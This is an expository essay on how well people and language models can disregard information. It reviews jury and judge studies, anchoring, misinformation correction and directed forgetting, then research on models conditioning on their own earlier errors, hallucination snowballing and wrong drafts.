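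Suppose a teacher grading an essay has seen the student's name. To correct for its effect, she must notice that it may be affecting her, want to remove the effect, know whether it has raised or lowered her grade and by how much, and be able to make the adjustment. If she thinks the name added five points when it added two, subtracting five will leave the grade three points too low. Jurors seem to make this kind of mistake at times. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* (Cope, 1988) reports that some overcorrect in the defendant's favour.

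Noticing the influence is hard because people have little access to how they form judgments. The last condition is also hard to meet, because information can change how a person understands everything that comes after it. In a well-known demonstration, people read vague instructions about sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once. They find the instructions baffling until they learn that the title is "washing clothes". After that, they can hardly be baffled by the instructions again, even if they decide not to think about laundry.

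Wilson and Brekke's conditions help explain why experiments on ignoring information give different results. Some people may be able to follow an instruction to ignore something but choose not to because they disagree with it. Others may want to follow it but not know how much to adjust their judgment.

### Evidence that a court has excluded

Courts rely on people's ability to disregard what they have heard. When a judge decides that jurors should not have heard some evidence, the judge usually tells them to ignore it. When there is no jury, the judge has to ignore it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested 265 American judges at training conferences. Each judge read several short cases. For each case, some judges saw only the admissible evidence, while others also saw inadmissible information.

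| What some judges learned | Decision | Judges who didn't know | Judges who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff had asked for $175,000 to settle | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The plaintiff had asked for $10 million to settle | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff had admitted to his lawyer that his claim was false | Ruled for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| The sexual history of a woman who said she had been assaulted | Convicted the defendant | 49% | 20% |
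| The plaintiff's fraud convictions, 14 or more years old | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the defendant had revealed in return for a promise not to use them | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| A search had found drugs and a murder weapon | Thought the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| The defendant had confessed after police denied him a lawyer | Convicted the defendant | 18% | 21% |

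In most of these cases the judges had to rule on the evidence themselves, and the last column includes only the judges who excluded it. A few very large awards exaggerate the effect of the settlement demands. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. The effect of the fraud convictions was only marginally significant.

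Leaving out the judges who admitted the evidence could have biased the comparison, because they may have differed from the others to begin with. But including them changes little in the case of the false claim. Of all 36 judges who heard what the plaintiff had told his lawyer, ten (28%) ruled for him. Some judges evidently doubted that they could ignore the conversation, and one drew an extra box on the questionnaire, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it.

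The last two cases in the table are the main exceptions, since the judges who knew about the search or the confession decided much as the others did. The search result surprised Wistrich and colleagues because nearly all studies of hindsight bias have found it. They suggest that judges may use rules of thumb for common situations, such as refusing to approve a search when a police officer says only that he smelled drugs. A judge who follows such a rule doesn't have to imagine how the search looked beforehand. But the study could easily have missed a small effect. It had only about a one in five chance of detecting an increase of ten percentage points in approval among judges who knew the result of the search.

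Mock jurors also have trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it supported, and a small but consistent effect remained even when jurors were told to ignore it. Jurors were more likely to comply when the judge gave a reason for excluding the evidence.

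Whether people disregard information also depends on the reason they are given for doing so. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997) had mock jurors read about a murder trial in which a secret recording pointed to the defendant's guilt. Jurors who read that the judge had excluded the recording because the police had obtained it illegally convicted more often than jurors who had never read about it. Those who read that the judge had excluded it because it was too hard to make out convicted no more often than jurors who had never read about it. So people could ignore the recording when they had reason to think it worthless, but many seem to have been unwilling to ignore it when it was probably accurate, perhaps because they didn't want to acquit a murderer.

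Inadmissible evidence is usually true and relevant, and someone who cares about reaching the right verdict may want to use it. Studies of such evidence are therefore less useful for judging whether people are able to disregard information. Sklansky argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that instructions to jurors probably work, though imperfectly, and that lawyers are too cynical about them.

Researchers have tried to make the instructions more effective. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested a package of four measures in two experiments. Mock jurors heard a reason to disregard the evidence and a reason to be suspicious of it, promised to disregard it, and wrote advice for future jurors. They convicted less often than the comparison groups, including one that had never heard the evidence. Jurors who disregarded the evidence would convict as often as that group, so the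 lower rate suggests that the package made them overcorrect.

### Information that turns out to be false

An excluded confession may be true, but people can also be influenced by something they know is false. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They gave the students false scores, so that some thought they had done very well and others very badly. The experimenters then explained that they had picked the scores at random before the task began. Even so, students given high scores rated both their performance and their likely future performance higher than students given low scores rated theirs.

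The students had just learned that the experimenters had lied to them, so some may not have believed the explanation. But a fuller explanation usually corrected their view of themselves. It described how people cling to first impressions after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the students learned about the influence and its direction.

False information persists partly because people have already used it to explain other things. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet contained paint cans and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when asked, for example, why the fire had produced so much smoke. The false information had less influence when a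 later report gave another cause, such as arson. Without another cause, readers who gave up the paint and gas had no explanation for the fire.

Descartes held that a person first understands a statement and then decides whether to accept it, while Spinoza held that to understand a statement is already to believe it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has defended Spinoza's view. If he is right, people who are tired or distracted may fail to take that further step and so believe something they would otherwise have rejected.

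Later reviews agree that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation without eliminating it, but they disagree about how much remains. Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, estimated the remaining influence at between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, which is large. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is large.

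### Starting from a number

An anchor is a number that influences a later estimate. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65, even though the spin was obviously irrelevant to the question.

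Tversky and Kahneman also found that people anchor on their own unfinished calculations. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw $8\times7\times6\times5\times4\times3\times2\times1$, and the other saw the same numbers in reverse order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards from there. Both groups had reason to know that their partial results were much too low, but neither raised them nearly enough.

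People also adjust too little from starting points they have chosen themselves. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2001) asked questions such as when George Washington became US president, which was in 1789. Many Americans start from 1776, when the country declared independence, and move forward because they know he took office later. They tend to stop too soon, at the first year that seems plausible.

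Effort helps more when people know which way to adjust. Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson (2010) paid people for accurate estimates. Payment moved their answers further from the anchor only when they were sure whether the anchor was too high or too low. This fits Wilson and Brekke's account, in which people who want to correct a judgment also need to know the direction of the bias.

Anchoring is among the largest and most reliable effects in psychology. Klein and colleagues (2014) tested thirteen findings on 36 groups of people in the Many Labs project, and the four anchoring questions produced some of the strongest results. However, the participants read true statements, such as "San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York." Someone might reasonably treat such a number as a hint, just as a judge might take a settlement demand as evidence of how badly the plaintiff was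 hurt. Anchoring is less reliable when people only happen to see a number and never compare it with what they are estimating. Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman (2002) found that small changes in the procedure can make this kind of anchoring disappear.

### Looking for a better move

A person's first idea can also stop them from finding a better one, even when they are looking for it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) studied it by asking strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position. White could win in five moves with a sequence most good players know, or in three with a less familiar one.

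Players who first saw the familiar win said they were looking for a shorter one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the win they had already found. When the researchers changed the position slightly to remove the familiar win, players of the same strength could find the shorter one. The first idea had changed where players looked without their noticing.

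In a companion paper, Bilalić and his colleagues estimated that the familiar solution made experts perform like players three standard deviations weaker. The most expert players were the least affected. Both studies were fairly small and used positions designed to produce the effect, so they don't show how often it makes players lose a game. But they show that a good first result can do harm, even though a player has no reason to discard it.

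### Forgetting on purpose

Trying not to think of something often fails. In a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and his colleagues, which Wistrich and colleagues describe, students tried not to think of a white bear but did so more than once a minute. Afterwards, when they were free to think of it, they did so more often than students who hadn't tried to suppress the thought. Wegner's explanation is that people have to keep the forbidden thought in mind to check that they aren't thinking it.

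People are better at setting information aside when they have something else to learn. In directed forgetting experiments, people study a list of words, and the experimenter tells some of them to forget it because it was only for practice. Everyone then studies a second list. When the experimenter later asks for both lists, the people told to forget the first one recall fewer of its words than the others do. They also recall more of the second list, so forgetting has reduced proactive interference, in which older memories get in the way of newer ones. This well-established finding is good evidence that people have some control over what they remember.

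However, the words are still in memory. When people see the first list again among other words, they usually recognise its words about as well as anyone else. A memory that someone can't recall may still affect their judgment. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork (2003) had participants read the names of people who weren't famous, and told some participants to forget the names. Those told to forget were later more likely to think the names belonged to celebrities. The names still seemed familiar, but these participants were less able to remember having just read them on a list.

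## Language models that build on their own errors

An experimenter can rewrite everything a language model has said so far and then ask it to continue, which no psychologist can do with a person. The model's context is its only record of the session, so it cannot check the altered version against anything else. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning.

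### A running sum

Each model received a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user sent one word, and the model had to add that word's number to the running total and reply with the result. If the first three words were worth 25, −31 and 88, the correct replies were 25, −6 and 82.

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only how reliably a model carries out simple steps. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge, because the user's words specify each step and the dictionary is in the context. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and told them to reply without writing out any working. All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models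 could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, so the errors came from doing both while keeping track of a total.

Each new total is scored by whether the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that previous total was wrong. If a model reports 40 when the total should be 57, and the next word is worth 8, a reply of 48 counts as correct for that turn. Even on this lenient measure, accuracy declined as the conversation went on.

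There were two likely reasons for the decline. Models often do worse as their context gets longer, whatever it contains, and these models were also reading more and more of their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones, in which they could set the share of wrong totals. Write $A_t(e)$ for a model's accuracy at turn $t$ when a share $e$ of its earlier replies is wrong. The decline by turn 100 then splits into two parts:

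$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \big[A_1 - A_{100}(0)\big] + \big[A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)\big].$$

The first bracket rules out errors as the cause by comparing turn 1 with turn 100 after an error-free history, and the second rules out length by comparing two histories of the same length. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a correct history, and 60% at turn 100 after a history in which half the totals are wrong. Its own errors then account for 30 points of the 38-point decline, and the other 8 points would occur without them.

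Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even after a correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies in that history rose. The first drop may not be entirely due to length, because the total starts at zero and so the first turn involves no adding. This doesn't affect the second drop.

Larger models did better on the first part only. Three models with more than 200 billion weights, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as Sinha and colleagues added more errors to the history.

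The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in their reasoning mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever the error rate, even when every earlier total was wrong, so on average they disregarded their errors in the strict sense. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that developers train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The second is that the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh and its new reasoning did not refer back to its old answers. When Sinha and colleagues prompted the Gemma3 models to reason step by step and kept their earlier reasoning in the context, errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

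A running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read another team's notes on failed runs by AI agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, an online shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because an agent that doesn't know how to do something will also repeat its mistakes, and nobody tested what these agents would have done with the errors removed from their histories.

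### Before and after the first mistake

Sinha and colleagues define a model's horizon as the number of steps at which its chance of having made no mistake drops to some level $s$. If it gets each step right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of getting through $H$ steps without a mistake is $p^H$. Setting this equal to $s$ and solving for $H$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

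With $s = 0.5$, a model that gets 90% of steps right has a horizon of about 7 steps. At 99% the horizon is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon. The paper's title refers to the way progress on short tasks can look slow while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

One might expect self-conditioning to shorten the horizon, but it can't. Let $p_t$ be the chance that a model gets step $t$ right, given that it has got every earlier step right. Its chance of reaching step $H$ without a mistake is

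$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_H.$$

Every factor describes a model whose history contains no errors. Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, and by then the horizon has ended. Qwen3-32B fell below 50% within 15 turns because of its error rate on clean histories, which must have averaged at least 4.5% a turn.

Self-conditioning affects the steps after a model's first mistake. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 80% from then on. Its horizon is 69 steps and its chance of a perfect run of 100 steps is 37%, the same as for a model that stays at 99%. But it will make about eight mistakes in 100 steps on average, while the other model will make one. The difference is unimportant if a single mistake ruins the task, but it matters a great deal in work such as programming, where people expect mistakes and the agent's job includes finding and fixing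 them.

Models make their first mistake sooner when each step is harder. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could keep a written count that went up by one each turn. Models fail at the running sum but not at this count because each turn of the sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition.

### Letters and repeated questions

In a running sum, the model needs its last total to work out the next one, so it can't simply ignore its earlier output. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, used a task without this dependence. The model reads a string of DNA letters and replaces each with its partner (A pairs with T, and C with G). The correct letter at each position depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake doesn't change which letter is correct.

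Amit and colleagues edited a model's partial answer, changing some correct letters to wrong ones or some wrong letters to correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. Errors in the earlier letters made the next one less likely to be right. Introducing errors lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it. The length of the answer also affected accuracy independently, but almost all of that effect appeared within the first 67 letters or so, while errors continued to affect accuracy after that.

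Models losing their place in a long string might explain part of this result, but probably not all of it. A model might keep its place by matching the letters it has just written to the input, and wrong letters would disrupt this. In that case the most recent letters should matter most, but Amit and colleagues found that the share of errors in the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters.

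Larger commercial models are also affected. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 problems about shapes, such as how many times two figures intersect. In one condition, the conversation already contained the question and a wrong answer from the model, and the user asked again without commenting on the answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 37%. When the user suggested the wrong answer instead, accuracy fell by 39%. Gemini lost accuracy even though it reasoned for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, so Sinha and colleagues' result for Qwen3 may not hold for every reasoning model or every kind of task.

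In three small models, one wrong earlier answer to a multiple-choice question reduced accuracy by 10 to 42%, and the loss grew to between 24 and 62% with five copies of that answer. A person who heard the same question six times would probably suspect that the first five answers had been wrong. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that read a failed draft before making a new attempt.

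The models mostly repeated the particular mistake they had read. Nam and colleagues picked the wrong answers at random from the options, so many were answers the model would have been unlikely to choose itself. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, a model choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have picked the inserted one a third of the time. After five wrong turns, the inserted answer accounted for between 65% and 94% of the errors that seven small models made.

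### Exposure bias and snowballing

A language model learns by predicting the next word of texts that people wrote. In use, it has to continue text that it wrote itself, including any mistakes, which it never had to do in training. Researchers feared that one bad word would leave the model continuing text unlike its training text, which would lead it to write more bad words. This problem became known as exposure bias, and *Generalization in Generation* (2019) traces the concern to papers from 2015 and 2016.

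The early evidence was mixed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that models did somewhat worse when reading their own output, but the loss was limited and did not grow as the text got longer. Models seemed able to recover from a poor start. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) defined exposure bias as the accumulation of errors and found it in models trained in the usual way. Both papers studied models far weaker than today's. Writing fluent prose also leaves more room for recovery than arithmetic does, since an awkward sentence needn't spoil the next one.

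Once chatbots became popular, the concern shifted from bad prose to false claims. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Over three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims it had made to support wrong answers, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

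Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", before doing any of the necessary work. The first word was therefore often a guess, which the models then justified in the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing. Their experiment shows that the models could recognize the error, because the same model rejected the same claim when the wrong answer was not in its context. However, the two questions also differed in difficulty, since checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than deciding whether the number is prime.

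*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing in newer models that were writing long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Over the same range, the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives the rate after an unsupported claim, which fell from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model was therefore more reliable than the smaller one even just after a mistake. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, which is true of the ratio between the two rates.

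These ratios also come from unaltered answers, in which two neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure detail. A model that doesn't know the detail will get both wrong. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by leaving out answers whose claims were all supported or all unsupported, but some topics within an answer will still be harder than others. Sinha's rewritten histories are better evidence that one error causes another.

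### How one answer reaches the next

These experiments show that earlier output affects later output, but not how. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked for the mechanism inside 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The models have 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

Armstrong asked each model two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is physically demanding. He wrote the first answer himself, in the model's own turn, and measured how the second answer changed when he switched the first from yes to no. The two conversations differed in only one token, so any difference in the model's computation came from that token. He did this for 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. In most models, the switch moved the probability of a second yes by 6 to 22 percentage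 points on average.

As a model processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong took the point for the answer token after a yes and subtracted the point after a no. The result is an arrow, which he calls the commitment direction of that question:

$$d_q = h(\text{yes}; q) - h(\text{no}; q).$$

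Here $h$ is the list of numbers at the answer token and $q$ is the question. The more closely two questions' arrows pointed the same way, the more an answer to one shifted the answer to the other in the same direction. This correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models.

Armstrong then averaged the arrows over many questions to get one shared direction for each model. He ablated this direction by fixing only the model's position along it at an ordinary average value across a range of layers. In every model, at most 17% of the first answer's effect on the second remained, compared with at least 75% when he did the same with a random direction. This is good evidence that the first answer influences the second mainly through the shared direction.

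The answer also spreads quickly to later tokens. When Armstrong removed the direction only at the answer token and in a single layer partway through the model, between 16% and 88% of the effect remained, because part of the answer had already reached later tokens by that layer. A person who has learned something false has similar difficulty discarding it after using it to explain other things.

Removing the direction brought some models, but not all, close to disregarding their first answer, meaning that they would answer the second question as if nobody had asked the first. Even with a refinement that avoided most side effects, removing it changed how three of the 19 chat models answered questions asked on their own, and one of them switched between yes and no on 40% of these questions. In such a model, the shared direction seems to carry part of the general tendency to say yes or no, as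 well as the influence of the earlier answer.

In 15 of the 22 models, answering yes to one question made a second yes less likely for most pairs of questions. Some of this is just consistency, since a person who calls a tomato a fruit may deny that it is a vegetable. But the direction of the effect also depended on training and wording. In one small Qwen3 model, a first yes made a second more likely in 12% of pairs when the instructions asked it to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when they asked it to answer as a helpful assistant.

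Armstrong's results don't show that the same direction causes the errors in a running sum. His questions had only two possible answers, and many had no correct one, such as whether a goat is cute. He inserted the first answers instead of letting the models produce them. He also turned off thinking in the Qwen3 models, the setting in which Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning.

### Defect or prediction

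A language model is first trained to predict text, and a good predictor should assign a higher probability to mistakes in a text that is already full of them. Self-conditioning can therefore result from good prediction, though it is natural to regard it as a defect when the model is supposed to give the right answer and its earlier errors make that less likely.

For example, suppose a transcript is equally likely to come from a careful writer, who gets 1% of answers wrong, or a careless one, who gets 20% wrong. Let $w$ be the probability that the writer is careless, given the answers so far. The chance that the next answer is wrong is

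$$0.01(1-w) + 0.2w.$$

Before a transcript contains any answers, the estimated chance that its author will get the next one wrong is 10.5%. This falls to 3% after ten correct answers and rises to nearly 20% after eight correct and two wrong ones. A program that continues the transcript with two wrong answers by imitating its author will make mistakes at about that higher rate, even if it could get every answer right.

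*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports an early example from programming. OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, produced more bugs when the code it was continuing already had subtle bugs, even when the instructions asked for correct code. The developers thought confusion from unfamiliar input was unlikely to be a large factor, because its training code contained plenty of similar bugs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) adds that the gap in performance between clean and buggy prompts grew with model size, although larger models wrote better code in both cases. It attributes this to prediction, since buggy code tends to come before more buggy code in the training data and larger models imitate that data better.

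If self-conditioning is a defect in handling difficult input, it should shrink as models become more capable, and errors in the context should cause mistakes of all kinds. If it instead comes from good prediction, it should persist or grow in larger models that still predict how the text continues. In that case, errors should lead to more errors of the same kind, correct answers should make further correct answers more likely, and it shouldn't matter much whether the model or someone else made the mistakes.

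Most of the evidence here fits prediction better. Larger models still showed the effect in the running sum. Nam's small models mainly repeated the inserted mistake, and the three commercial models lost about as much accuracy from a wrong answer suggested by a user as from one presented as their own. Correct examples also had a strong effect. After seeing the same correct program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a single solution in all 50 attempts at three of the five problems. It had previously written between 3 and 27 different solutions to those problems.

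The prediction account doesn't easily explain some results, though. It implies that a history of correct totals should make later totals more likely to be correct, yet accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after such a history. A decline caused by length itself could be masking the benefit. Armstrong's finding that a first answer often shifts the second in the opposite direction is also hard to explain as simple imitation. Many of the models in these experiments have also been further trained to be helpful, so they are no longer pure predictors.

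Even if the prediction is reasonable, acting on it may not be. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from the records of an expert who always knows where the prize is. When the model reads that the expert has opened box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there. Now the model has to choose for itself without knowing, and it happens to pick box 1. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it will become certain that the prize is in box 1, when the chance is still one half:

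$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{expert picks 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{pick 1})) = \tfrac12.$$

The $do$ marks an action the model takes itself, which is not evidence of where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

When a model reads its own wrong totals, they may be good evidence that it is unreliable at this task. A person who noticed several mistakes in a column of sums could reasonably become less confident and start checking each line, but the mistakes are no reason to get the next sum wrong. A model whose job is to imitate text should produce whatever is likely to come next, even if that is another mistake. In an agent that is supposed to get the sum right, the same behaviour is a defect, even when the prediction behind it is good.

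The two readings also differ on whether the model could do better while the errors remain in its context. If the errors damage its ability to add, changing its aim won't help. If the model is imitating an unreliable author, it can still add, and training it to aim for correct answers should let it do so. The Qwen3 reasoning models, which had such training, could still add with errors in their context.

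## Whether knowing a result is wrong is enough

Nobody told the models in the running-sum experiment which of their earlier totals were wrong. So a model that trusted those totals, and did worse when they were wrong, may have been acting on misleading evidence, which is consistent with free disposal.

Suppose a model receives a problem together with a wrong draft solution, and the instructions state that the draft's answer is wrong. The model then has no reason to trust that answer. If it can disregard the draft, it should do at least as well as it does without the draft in its context. It might even do slightly better, because it can rule out one answer. Someone who guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, or 33% of the time after ruling out a wrong one. People often fail comparable tests, like the readers who remembered that the closet was empty but still blamed the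 paint for the smoke.

### Wrong drafts

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on eight sets of problems. Four sets came from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of two American high school mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The other four covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning about short programs (CRUXEval-I) and an arithmetic puzzle called the Game of 24. GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini, the only commercial models, attempted only the competition problems.

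For each set, Cheng and colleagues collected answers from the three open-weight models that did best. They kept only the problems to which these models had given at least two right answers and at least two wrong ones, so every problem was hard but solvable. They then gave each model a problem with one or two of the wrong answers as drafts. They asked it to check each draft step by step, say whether it was correct, and write a solution, without yet telling it that the drafts were wrong.

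Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the competition problems. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 with one wrong draft. GPT-5 hardly changed on the same problems, going from 88.8% to 88.1%, which is one fewer right answer in 160. On AIME 2025 it fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, or 12 fewer in 208. That set had only 13 problems, so it is hard to say how much GPT-5 would lose on others. More attempts didn't make up the loss for the weaker models. With five tries at each AIME 2024 problem, GPT-OSS-20B found the right answer at least once 83% of the time without a draft and 40% of the time with a wrong one.

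Part of GPT-OSS-20B's loss seems to come from the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues left that instruction out, the model scored 41.3% on AIME 2024 with a wrong draft in its context, so it lost about 11 points instead of 34. The larger GPT-OSS-120B also did better on the competitions without the instruction. The instruction made little difference to the competition scores of the Qwen3 and Nvidia Nemotron models.

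### How close an answer stays to the draft

The Game of 24 can be used to measure how much of a draft remains in the next answer. The player must use arithmetic to combine four given numbers into 24, using each number once. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with each operation above the two things it combines. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one number or operation.

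For example, suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is $(1+3)\times(4-2)$, which equals 8. Replacing the minus with a plus gives $(1+3)\times(4+2)=24$, so this answer is at distance 1 from the draft. Another correct answer, $(1\times2)\times(4\times3)$, has the same shape but differs from the draft in two operations and two numbers, so it is at distance 4.

After reading a wrong draft, models wrote answers that were closer to that draft, on average, than their clean-slate answers were. This remained true when the instructions no longer said that the model could reuse sound ideas. This closeness isn't an error in itself, as the first answer in the example shows, but it means that the draft influenced how the models built their answers even when they didn't copy it.

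### What the choice of problems and drafts hides

These losses are weak evidence of how drafts affect a model in ordinary use. The selection left out problems that the strongest open-weight models almost always solved, where a wrong draft would probably do less harm. On MMLU, for instance, it kept 569 of 2,629 questions. The competition sets contained only 10 to 21 problems each.

More importantly, every draft was wrong. With a correct draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1% on the AIME 2024 problems. If a share $r$ of the drafts is right, its average score with a draft is roughly

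$$73.1\,r + 17.5\,(1-r),$$

which is higher than its clean-slate score once $r$ is above about 62%. The three models that supplied the drafts solved these problems between 65% and 84% of the time. A random selection of their drafts would therefore probably have helped GPT-OSS-20B on average. Its own drafts would probably have hurt it, because it is right only 52% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues' test of repeated refinement fits this estimate. They had GPT-OSS-20B solve a problem, gave it its own solution as a draft, and repeated the process several times. The drafts included both right and wrong solutions, but the model's accuracy gradually fell from one round to the next. Taking the most common answer from several independent attempts, by contrast, steadily improved accuracy. Reading its own work therefore made this model less accurate, though Cheng and colleagues chose it because wrong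 drafts affected it so strongly.

### Drafts labelled as wrong

The labelled test avoids most of this difficulty. A draft's wrong answer can't mislead a model that knows the answer is wrong, so it no longer matters that every draft was bad. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on six open-weight models. They told each model several times that the draft's answer was incorrect, and instructed it not to copy that answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

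| Model | AIME 2024: clean slate | Wrong draft | Labelled wrong draft | MMLU: clean slate | Wrong draft | Labelled wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 67.6 | 42.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 58.9 | 22.7 | 50.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 67.3 | 32.7 | 80.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 60.6 | 56.5 | 23.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 70.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 |
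| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 61.7 | 27.8 | 66.1 |

Across all eight problem sets, the models did worse with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft in 42 of 48 comparisons. Five of the six exceptions were on MMLU, where the label rules out one of the options and there is less reasoning for a draft to distort. The label also ruled out an option on the GPQA science questions, but all six models still did worse there than with no draft. GPT-OSS-120B did worse on all four competitions when the draft was labelled than when it wasn't, and it isn't clear why.

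The comparison is still flawed because the labelled prompt told the models to check the draft for mistakes and allowed them to reuse its sound ideas, while the clean-slate prompt only asked them to solve the problem. The checking instruction alone seems to hurt the GPT-OSS models, so their results are hard to interpret. The Nemotron and Qwen3 results are better evidence. On the competition problems, these models scored 1 to 16 points lower with a labelled draft in 15 of 16 comparisons. The label usually reduced the loss caused by the draft but seldom eliminated it.

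A model might follow an argument less well when someone else supplies the verdict, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at the runs where the draft was unlabelled and the model correctly judged it wrong. Nemotron-7B did better in these runs than without a draft, scoring 83.1% on AIME 2025 compared with 67.8%. GPT-OSS-20B did worse, scoring 28.5% on AIME 2024 compared with 51.9%.

This comparison favours the models, because a model that spots the mistake is more likely to have understood the problem. That may explain some of Nemotron's gain, but GPT-OSS-20B did badly despite this advantage. In those runs it had found the error and could still have written any solution, but like the woman with the faulty spreadsheet, it may still have been influenced by the error.

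### Two partial remedies

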